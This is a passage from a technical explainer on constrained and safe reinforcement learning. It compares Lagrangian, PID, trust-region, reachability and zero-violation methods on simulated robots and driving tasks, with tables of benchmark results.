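| CarCircle | plain Lagrangian | 46.7% ± 20.2 | 33.5 |
| CarCircle | PID | 52.8% ± 17.6 | 31.2 |
| CarCircle | ADRC | 21.4% ± 13.1 | 18.9 |

The limit applies to the average cost, so the last column is closer to what the algorithms were designed to control. Only ADRC on CarCircle had an average cost below 25 over training. On that task, PID broke the limit more often than the plain method but by smaller amounts, so its average cost was slightly lower. With five runs and spreads this wide, the difference between PID and the plain method could be due to chance on either task.

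A slow multiplier is only one of several causes of violations, and the robot and the learning algorithm matter as much as the multiplier rule. On three of four tasks with a legged robot, even the plain method exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes. On CarButton, policies trained with DDPG or TD3 instead of PPO exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes under all three rules. Both DDPG and TD3 learn from stored experience.

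### A price that arrives late

The plain multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it is highest just as the cost falls back to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall. It is lowest just as the cost rises back to the limit, so the penalty is weakest when a new violation begins. Stooke and colleagues recorded this pattern in a simulated robot, where the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

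A faster multiplier shortens the delay in which the policy can violate its limit, but one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Stooke and colleagues also point out that the convergence proofs rely on a slow multiplier, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Cost estimates that are too low

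A well-timed penalty does not help if the critic underestimates the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) traces the problem to how policies use noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Each estimate is right on average, but if the policy takes the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.5 three times out of four, so it averages 0.75. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.5.

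When the critic underestimates the cost of a state, it uses that estimate to calculate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads backwards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, choosing the highest of several noisy reward estimates makes rewards look too large. Selecting for low cost makes costs look too small in the same way, so dangerous actions look safe and the policy tries them for their reward.

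Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training for CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, so the problem affects both trust-region and Lagrangian algorithms.

Violations during learning are worst when costs are rare. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* tested an algorithm, COX-Q, with and without its safeguards on exploration. The safeguards made little difference on navigation tasks, where the robot seldom meets an obstacle. The critics underestimated costs early in training, when the policies also broke their limits. The paper concludes that the cost estimate is the main bottleneck in such tasks and that how the robot explores matters less.

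### Fewer crashes, less to learn from

A policy that rarely crashes produces few examples of crashes. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this scarcity as the main reason CMDP methods often fail to eliminate violations.

If a car crashes once in every 1,000 drives and learns from batches of 100 drives, about nine batches in ten contain no crash. Those batches give the critic no example of what to avoid, and a Lagrangian method lowers its multiplier because the measured crash rate is zero. In a batch with one crash, the measured rate is 1%, ten times the true rate, and the multiplier rises sharply. As the policy becomes safer, these corrections become rarer and overstate the crash rate by a larger factor.

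Trust-region methods depend on the same data. CPO's guarantee for each update depends on an estimated cost and a critic that may be biased. Zhang and colleagues' proofs include a worst-case bound on the sampling error. If an episode's discounted cost can be anything up to 100, and training takes 1,000 updates of 20 episodes each, the bound ensures, with 95% confidence, only that every cost estimate is within 51 of the true value. That is too loose to be useful when the cost limit is 25. Reducing the error to 5 would take about 2,100 episodes per update. Typical errors are much smaller, but a guarantee for every update has to cover the worst case.

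### When no fixed price works

More data and better critics would reduce all of these errors. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that remains even when every estimate is exact.

One example is a robot that monitors three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by a coin toss at every step, which gives each region exactly a third of the time.

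A Lagrangian method tries to produce this behaviour with a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The best policy depends on the two multipliers:

| Multipliers | Best policy for that reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | return to R₀ at every opportunity | half the time in R₀, so R₁ and R₂ cannot both get a third |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stay in R₁ | no time in R₂ |
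| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stay in R₂ | no time in R₁ |
| both exactly 1 | any policy at all | the reward cannot single out the right one |

No choice of the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ makes the required policy the only best one. The fast-or-slow car has the same difficulty when its multiplier is 40. The difficulty arises whenever a constrained problem needs a policy that chooses actions at random, as many do. An ordinary reward can always be maximised without random choices, so the correct multipliers must leave several policies tied for best, and some of those policies break the limit.

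Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state:

1. During training, draw states and multipliers at random, and train one network to choose the best action for each combination.
2. In use, set the multipliers to zero and run the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Raise the multiplier of each requirement that fell short in those steps, lower the multiplier of each that was exceeded, and repeat from step 2 with the new values.

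In the monitoring example, a round lasted 10 steps and the multiplier's step size was 0.5. Each round with no visit to R₁ raises λ₁ by about 0.17, so seven such rounds in a row take it from zero to above 1. If λ₂ is lower at that point, the robot stays in R₁, and each full round there lowers λ₁ by about 0.33. Each multiplier tracks how far the robot has fallen short of the required time in its region, much as the remaining budget does in Castellano and colleagues' method. The average over all rounds meets the requirements, although no single round does.

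The standard method also switches between policies in this example, but much later than it should. In one run of 400,000 rounds, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not respond until about round 390,000 because the network had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violation larger. The augmented network switches at once because it has already learned a response to every multiplier.

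If a strictly safe policy exists and the measured averages are unbiased, the remedy meets every requirement over the long term in each individual run, with probability one. In a larger simulated test, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. However, the multipliers must keep updating after training, and they respond only after a shortfall has occurred. This delay is acceptable when a recommender must give each group of creators a minimum share of views, but not when a car must avoid crashes, because the car would become more careful only after crashing.

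### The average policy and the last one

Many convergence results for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of all the policies produced during training and guarantee little about any one of them. The fast-or-slow car, for example, met its limit on average, but none of its policies had the right mix of speeds.

To use the average policy, a designer would have to store every version of the network and pick one at random for each run. Averaging the networks' parameters does not work, because the output of a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters. Designers usually deploy the last policy instead, or one near the end of training.

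*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated two-legged robot trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but earned little reward. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs because different runs were at different points in the cycle.

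ReLOAD aims to make the last policy converge. At each update it replaces the current gradient g with

2 × (current g) − (previous g)

which assumes that the latest change will continue. If the multiplier has risen from 36 to 40, the policy learns as if it were already 44. If the cost has fallen from 0.05 to 0.04, the multiplier responds as if it were 0.03.

The simplest test is a game in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, the players spiral away from the solution, reaching 1.64 times their starting distance after 100 steps. With ReLOAD's correction, they spiral inwards to about 0.61 times the starting distance.

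Both the policy and the multiplier need the correction. Moskovitz and colleagues show that in some problems the last policy still fails to converge if only one of them has it. Correcting the multiplier amounts to adding a proportional term with the same gain as the integral term. This resembles PID control, but PID methods don't apply the correction to the policy.

In a simulated game, a paddle had to catch falling balls while limiting its time on the left side of the screen. The standard method either stayed too long on the left or ignored the balls that fell there. ReLOAD waited on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball. The two-legged robot learned to walk on its knees. The team also tested ReLOAD on five robot tasks that it chose because they cause oscillation. After a deduction for violations, ReLOAD finished with a higher reward than the alternatives, including PID control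 and a fixed multiplier set to its estimated best value.

The convergence proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, which makes the problem convex. The proof does not extend to neural networks, and some oscillation remained when they were tested. Even when the proof applies, it covers only the end result of training and gives no limit on violations during training.

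### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

ADRC, one of several recent methods that try to improve the multiplier, produced the lowest violation rates in the first table. Much of the improvement comes from its moving target. On another task, RacecarGoal, PPO with ADRC exceeded the limit in 33% of training episodes, compared with 65% without the moving target and 79% with PID. However, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, which is still below PID but undercuts the claim that ADRC needs little tuning.

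Reducing violations also lowered reward in some tests. In a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, ADRC with TRPO, a trust-region predecessor of PPO, cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, but average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081.

Other researchers use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a smooth penalty that grows faster as the violation gets larger. Stooke and colleagues had noted that such a penalty damps oscillation much as proportional control does. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The policy reached its safety threshold sooner and the multiplier was steadier than with the standard Lagrangian, but training took nearly three times as long as with a simpler Lagrangian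 algorithm.

A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight on an empty road and at a busy junction. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier, partly because they can wrongly extend a high penalty weight from a hazard to the safe area around it. The paper uses an augmented Lagrangian to reduce the oscillation and reports more stable training.

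Gao and colleagues correct the cost estimates instead. Their algorithm, MICE, stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. When the robot approaches one of them, MICE adds an extra cost that increases with the current state's similarity to the stored ones. The extra cost shrinks if the critic's estimates rise above the measured costs.

In tests on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six seeds per method, MICE broke the limit much less than the PID method did and earned similar or higher reward. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well, and adding 5 caused more violations than adding 3, so the extra cost evidently has to be concentrated near danger.

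MICE improves the worst-case guarantee only modestly. It subtracts the expected total of the extra cost from CPO's bound, but the margin in that bound can be far larger than the amount subtracted. MICE also needs examples of unsafe states. Collecting these is too expensive in driving, so Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data.

COX-Q addresses the harm done by exploration. Algorithms that learn from stored experience can collect it with a policy that explores more than the one they are training, so limiting the trained policy's cost does not limit the cost of collecting data. COX-Q explores by shifting each action in a direction that is promising according to its critics' estimates. If the estimated cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes only half the shift. If the estimated cost is already over the limit, it searches for a direction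 that neither raises estimated cost nor lowers estimated reward.

On simulated robots with a speed limit, this method kept the cost of exploration near or below the limit for most of training. However, it depends on accurate critics and, according to the paper, does not control the cost effectively when their estimates are poor, especially early in training.

The same paper tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a driving simulator with other vehicles that react to the learner's car. The cost limit was 0.01 and a collision cost 10, so almost any collision rate would exceed the limit. The comparison included PPO with PID control, soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier, and two newer algorithms: CAL, which makes cautious cost estimates, and ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost of doing so. In each cell, the first number is the count of collisions and departures from the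 road over 512,000 training steps, excluding the first 5,120. The second is the count of collisions in 2,000 test drives.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 3,697 / 331 | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 1,570 / 194 | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 186 | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 97 | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
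| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

During training, COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC. It also had the fewest test collisions in two of the three scenarios. In the third, overtaking, ORAC had two fewer collisions than COX-Q but ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 drives, while COX-Q never ran out of time. CAL was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, most clearly at the intersection. The team trained each method only once per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

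COX-Q's trained policy crashed in about 5% of overtaking drives, 0.6% of drives through the intersection and 1% of drives at the T-junction. To reach those rates, it collided or left the road more than a thousand times in each scenario during training. Some of the overtaking collisions may have been unavoidable, because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

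## What happens when no violation is permitted?

With a non-negative cost and a limit of zero, a policy can be at or above the limit but never below it. Most constrained algorithms need some room below the limit. Without it, Lagrangian methods can raise the penalty on cost but never lower it, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) can ignore reward for most of its training.

### A multiplier that cannot fall

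The multiplier step adds β(C(θ) − d) to λ. When d is zero, this amount is never negative, so λ rises with every violation and never falls.

In the fast-or-slow example this does no harm. With β = 50, each fast policy adds 5 to λ, which passes 40 after nine updates. The car drives slowly from then on, which is the best behaviour that a limit of zero allows, and the oscillation disappears. But a neural network has many accidents before it learns to steer, and each one permanently raises λ. Suppose λ has reached 400 by the time the network drives well. If the critic then wrongly estimates the risk of a manoeuvre at 0.01, the penalty is 4 units of reward, as much as the whole gain from driving fast.

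Wagner and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods become very sensitive to the starting value of λ. A low value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a high one can make the policy overcautious for the rest of training. The theory also offers less support, because a strictly safe policy would need a cost below zero.

### How recovery steps teach the wrong lesson

When the cost limit is zero, CPO can optimize reward only if some policy within the trust region has a cost of exactly zero. Otherwise it takes a recovery step, which ignores reward. On a task where a simulated car drives in circles, most of CPO's updates were at 90° or more to the reward gradient, so they either did nothing to raise reward or lowered it.

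Wagner and colleagues use a small deterministic example to show that recovery can also produce the wrong kind of safety. In the first state, action a leads to a second state worth a reward of 1, and action b does not. In the second state, a is unsafe and b is harmless. The best policy takes a and then b, which earns the reward without taking an unsafe action. A driving equivalent would be a shortcut through a junction where overtaking is dangerous and waiting is safe.

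The expected cost is proportional to p × q, where p is the probability of entering the second state and q is the probability of taking the unsafe action there. A recovery step can lower the cost by reducing either one. The step never raises p, because leaving p alone would give a lower cost with a smaller change of policy. Recovery can never finish, because q shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The KL divergence would become infinite if a new policy completely dropped an action that the old one sometimes took.

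If p and q both start at one half, with very small updates and a negligible discount, q falls towards zero while p settles at one third. The policy becomes almost perfectly safe but earns only a third of the available reward, because it has learned to avoid the junction when it only needed to stop overtaking there.

### Asking for part of the safety gain

SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, demands less safety from each update and leaves more of the step for reward:

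maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − εₖ and average KL divergence ≤ δ

εₖ = β( C(πₖ) − c*ₖ )

Here πₖ is the current policy and c*ₖ is the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. β is a "safety bias" between 0 and 1, unrelated to the step size above. If the current cost is 10, the lowest cost in the trust region is 6 and β is 0.75, the new policy's cost must be at most 7. Some policy always satisfies this condition, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. Setting β to 1 makes the algorithm equivalent to CPO, except that ties during recovery go to the policy with more reward.

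The convergence theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. From any starting policy, the cost converges to the minimum that any policy can achieve, which is zero if a zero-cost policy exists. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest available among the lowest-cost policies. The proof uses the fact that the cost never rises. If the cost settled above that minimum, a mixture of the current policy and a better one would lie within the trust region, and the update would have to achieve part of the better policy's cost reduction. The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves every update exactly, using the true reward and cost of each candidate policy, and it gives no rate of convergence.

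The practical version computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then blends them in the proportion that just meets the required cost reduction. The earlier two-parameter example, in which only the second parameter affects cost, shows what this gains and loses when the policy is too far over its limit for one step to reach it. With β = 0.75:

| Update | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
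|---|---|---|---|
| CPO recovery | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| SB-TRPO, solved exactly | (0.66, −0.75) | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| SB-TRPO, blended | (0.10, −0.75) | −0.65 | −0.75 |

The blend loses most of the advantage here because its two components partly cancel, but it avoids a numerically fragile calculation. With exact gradients and a small enough step, it always lowers cost. It is guaranteed not to lower reward only if the best step for cost does not point against the reward gradient, and in this example it does.

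### What the algorithms achieved at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten baseline algorithms on seven simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Small wheeled robots had to circle, push a box or reach a goal at the difficulty level with the most hazards, and two other robots had to move under a speed limit. Every baseline had a violation limit of zero. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds.

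The team's main measure is the safety probability, the share of episodes with no violation. The second, safe reward, is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero reward. The table shows two of the tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian is the trust-region counterpart of PPO-Lagrangian, and FOCOPS is a simpler relative of CPO.

| Method | Point Goal: safety probability | Point Goal: safe reward | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward |
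|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 7.5 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.86 | 7.5 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.96 | 8.1 |

A negative reward on Point Goal means the robot tended to move away from its goal. Videos of a similar task show robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO staying out of the area that contains both the goal and the hazards, much as in the two-state example. On Car Circle, robots trained with these methods moved back and forth near the centre.

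SB-TRPO offered the best compromise on Point Goal, but it still broke the zero-violation limit in about a third of episodes. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and they recommend adding safeguards during deployment. The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO, because the team tuned β lightly but left the baselines at their library's default settings.

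### A requirement or a tuning knob?

A designer who finds zero too strict can raise the limit. Wagner and colleagues object that designers then adjust the limit until training works, so it no longer describes what is acceptable. They estimate that the workable cost limit is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a box-pushing task and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks.

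The objection was tested by raising the limit to 15 for four baselines. Each cell lists the safety probability, then the safe reward.

| Method | Limit | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.99 / −3.8 |
| CPO | 15 | 0.54 / 8.3 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.88 / −2.2 | 0.97 / −18 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 0.69 / 11 | 0.66 / 1.2 | 0.009 / 0.05 |
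| RCPO | 0 | 0.90 / 10 | 0.85 / −0.01 | 0.67 / 7.0 |
| RCPO | 15 | 0.61 / 9.4 | 0.71 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.81 / 11 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.33 / 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | 0.44 / 6.8 | 0.82 / −0.18 | 0 / 0 |

The results on the swimming robot support the objection. A limit of 15 is so loose for that task that almost every episode contained a violation. On the other two tasks, a positive limit worked better than the team's summary suggests. The summary says that the baselines became less safe on the easier tasks without substantially better rewards. But on Car Circle, safe reward rose from under 1 to 8.3 for CPO and 11 for C-TRPO, even though unsafe episodes count as zero. On Point Goal, the difference between C-TRPO with a limit of 15 and SB-TRPO was within the spread between seeds.

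SB-TRPO also has a parameter to tune, β, though people are unlikely to mistake it for a statement of how many crashes are acceptable. As β rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the policies trade reward for safety along a nearly straight line. According to the theorem, the value of β should not affect where training ends as long as it is below 1, so this dependence suggests that training was still well short of that end point after 20 million steps. Other choices matter as much. At the same β, estimating advantages with a critic instead of from whole episodes lowered safety on Point Goal from 0.68 to 0.51 and raised safe reward from 1.6 to 5.0.

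### A separate limit for every starting point

When a constraint limits only the average cost over episodes, low costs from safe starting states can offset high costs from dangerous ones. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from each starting state separately, wherever some policy can achieve that. Its algorithm, FAC, replaces the single multiplier with a network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

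The multiplier also shows how hard the limit is to meet from the robot's current state. It falls to zero where the limit is easy to meet, settles at a positive value where the limit restricts the policy, and grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit. In practice, the team treated values above 2 as infinite. In one simulated episode, moving blocks hemmed the robot in and the multiplier passed 2. The robot turned and waited, and the multiplier dropped once the blocks had moved away.

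Ma and colleagues tested FAC on two navigation tasks, with a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous actions. They called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that limit. FAC had 3 dangerous episodes in 100 tests on one task and 8 on the other, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods had between 47 and 77. The baselines' results are expected when only the average is limited, because about half of episodes exceed the limit if their shares of dangerous actions are spread evenly around it. However, FAC earned less reward than every baseline on both tasks. Its share of dangerous actions was also only about 6%, so a single multiplier with a tighter limit might have closed part of the gap in dangerous episodes.

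One of the paper's theorems states that, under convexity assumptions, the best policy under separate limits on each state earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a limit on the average. But another theorem shows that, if every starting state can be made safe, any policy that meets the separate limits also meets the average one. In that case, the best policy under the separate limits is also allowed under the average limit, so it can at most earn the same reward as the best policy there.

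### States from which every policy fails

FAC still limits an expected total. Reachability methods start with a stricter test of whether the system can stay safe forever from a given state. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car has not yet crashed, but no policy can prevent the crash. The largest feasible set consists of all states from which at least one policy avoids every future violation.

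Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to estimate the worst moment still to come instead of a total cost. Let h(s) be a safety measure that is positive only in a violation. The value of a state under a policy is then

V(s) = max( h(s), V(s′) )

where s′ is the next state. For the car, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle and suppose the policy brakes fully. From 50 metres away the car stops with 10 metres to spare, so V is −10. From 30 metres away it would overrun by 10 metres, so V is +10, although h is still −30. A cost that is zero until impact gives no such warning.

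The policy maximises reward from states where V can be kept at or below zero (the feasible set), and from all other states it minimises the worst violation. Nobody knows the boundary of the feasible set in advance, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, names finding the largest feasible set as the main difficulty. Yu and colleagues therefore train on all starting states with a separate multiplier for each, and cap the multipliers so that they do not grow without limit in states where violation is unavoidable. For those states, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains the policy to return to the feasible set with the smallest discounted total of violations.

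In one simulation, a drone had to follow a circle while staying within a height range. Yu and colleagues' method learned to avoid all violations and still tracked the circle closely. A competing method with a hand-designed safety function also had no violations, but its drone only flew horizontally. The convergence proof for Yu and colleagues' method assumes deterministic motion and finitely many states, and it guarantees only a locally optimal policy. The method also causes more violations early in training because it explores right up to the boundary.

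*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, November 2026) combines a measure of future danger with a new way of settling conflicts between reward and safety. The method scores each state by how soon and how badly the policy will violate a constraint. In the simplest case, the score is γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps from a crash scores 0.90, one 200 steps away scores 0.13, and one from which the policy never crashes scores zero.

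When the directions that improve reward and safety conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds what remains. In the two-parameter example, this gives (0.71, −0.29) before scaling, which raises reward by 0.41 and lowers cost by 0.29. With exact gradients and a small enough step, reward and safety both improve unless the two directions are exactly opposed. SB-TRPO lowers cost faster in this example but does worse on reward.

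Hao and colleagues tested the method on simulated emergency braking, where they could calculate the best possible behaviour. From 15 starting states, their policy never hit the obstacle, and its driving cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe from all 15, but its driving cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and P3O each failed from at least one starting state. On a goal-reaching task, violations occurred in 4.9% of episodes with the new method and 50% with CPO. Wagner and colleagues tested CPO on the same type of task and found violations in only 14% of episodes, so rates from different papers are not comparable even for the same algorithm.

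Other methods constrain individual actions directly. For instance, *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) trains a network that maps each proposed action into a learned set of allowed actions.

### Naming a small risk instead

Several research groups have abandoned zero violations as a formal target and aim for a high probability of safety instead. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls a guarantee of perfect safety impractical when the system's behaviour is unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to sensor noise, outside disturbances and uncertainty in the learned model. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the probability of reaching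 an unsafe state and adds that setting the cap above zero can also improve reward.

Mestres and colleagues require the whole episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Each update follows the reward gradient as closely as possible but may use up only a fixed fraction of the remaining slack in the constraint. If the policy is over the limit, the update must remove a fixed fraction of the excess. They prove that if the first policy is safe, the violation stays small throughout training with high probability. How small it stays depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update.

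That guarantee requires a lot of data. To estimate the probability of an unsafe episode to within one percentage point at each of 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall, the formula requires about 226,000 episodes per update, plus more for the gradient. The experiments used fewer episodes than the formula requires.

A probability is also hard to learn from. When the team gave the algorithm only one signal per episode, safe or unsafe, learning tended to stall, so they switched to a cost at each step that rises near the boundary, with a total allowance of δ per episode. For a 1% risk over 500 steps, that is an average of 0.00002 unsafe events per step. This is stricter than the original requirement, but it worked better. In a simulated squatting task, a humanoid robot trained this way had fewer violations than with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, though a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well.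 The team then ran its policies on a real humanoid and a real drone, which avoided moving obstacles.

### Zero or a small number?

A limit of zero violations works best when the policy fully controls the harm. For example, when a hopping robot had to stay under a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO both reached a safety probability of 1.0 with high reward. A self-driving car's policy likewise controls the car's speed and position on the road, so a limit above zero would only permit avoidable violations.

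Collisions are different because other drivers can cause them. Suppose slow driving earns a reward of 6 with a crash risk of 0.001, while a parked car earns nothing and never crashes. Under a limit of zero, parking is the best choice, and SB-TRPO's theorem guarantees that the ideal algorithm will converge to it. If a risk of 0.001 is permitted, slow driving is the best choice. The designer could instead penalize only crashes that the car causes, but the simulator would have to assign fault correctly every time.

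No amount of testing can show that the risk of a violation is zero. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% per episode takes about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a violation. Wagner and colleagues measure success by the share of episodes without a violation, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. Even a designer who trains towards zero therefore needs to decide, before testing, what failure rate would be too high to deploy the car.

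## Can a learner avoid every violation?

A learner that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings cannot rule out violations and still be sure of finding the best permitted policy. If the learner starts from a policy that its designer knows to be safe, it can keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode, although the actual cost of an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

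### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a car at a junction can wait or overtake. It has waited many times without harm and has never overtaken. Overtaking might be harmless and save time, or it might cause a crash. If everything else is the same, waiting produces the same data in either case.

A learner's choices depend on its data, so it behaves identically in both worlds until it first overtakes. Since overtaking in the dangerous world causes a crash, a learner that is certain never to crash there never overtakes in the harmless world either, and loses time on every drive there. Choosing at random does not help, because the probability of trying the manoeuvre is the same in both worlds.

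*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that a learner that must be safe in every round may never be able to choose the best safe action. If every action known to be safe earns at least c less than the best safe action, and even perfect knowledge of the results of those known actions would not reveal whether any other action is safe, the learner loses at least c per round forever. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that, without further assumptions, a learner in a CMDP cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it.

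The argument fails if safe actions reveal something about untried ones. For example, if crash risk is known to rise only gradually with speed, driving safely at 30 km/h is evidence about the risk at 31 km/h. Prior knowledge can also come from a shield that blocks dangerous actions, or from a policy already shown to be safe, which most of the theory relies on.

### Regret and two ways to add up violations

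Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the limit:

regret = Σₖ [ J(π*) − J(πₖ) ]

where πₖ is the policy used in episode k and π* is the best permitted policy. If regret grows as √K over K episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to K, as it does for the car that never overtakes, the learner never catches up.

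There are two common ways to measure total violation:

with cancellation: max( 0, Σₖ [ C(πₖ) − d ] )

without cancellation: Σₖ max( 0, C(πₖ) − d )

Here are four invented episodes with a cost limit of 10, in which the best permitted policy earns 50:

| Episode | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Excess only | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +4 | 4 | 58 | −8 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 42 | +8 |
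| 3 | 13 | +3 | 3 | 56 | −6 |
| 4 | 7 | −3 | 0 | 44 | +6 |
| Total | | 0 | 7 | | 0 |

If episodes can cancel each other out, this learner has no violation and no regret, even though it broke its limit in half of them. Lagrangian methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier tend to oscillate around the limit, and Müller and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for these methods all allowed this cancellation.

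Letting safer episodes cancel out violations is reasonable for a shared budget of notifications, but not for crashes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) also gives heat stress in a power grid and automated anaesthesia as examples where harm does not average out. Even the stricter measure adds up policies' expected costs, not actual crashes.

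### Starting from a known safe policy

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) presented OptPess-LP, an algorithm that starts with a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit. The algorithm also needs to know that expected cost. They proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit, and regret grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes.

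The algorithm combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and the uncertainty in its estimates shrinks as 1/√N after N tries. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated reward, so rarely tried actions look attractive. It also adds a multiple to the estimated cost, so the same actions look dangerous. Each episode goes as follows:

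1. Update the estimates of rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
2. Calculate the pessimistic cost of the safe policy. If it is not yet below the midpoint between that policy's true cost and the limit, run the safe policy again to collect more data.
3. Otherwise, take all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

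The second step is needed because early uncertainty is so large that even the safe policy can appear to break the limit. Optimism keeps the learner from staying with the safe policy forever. Pessimism makes estimation errors reduce reward instead of causing violations.

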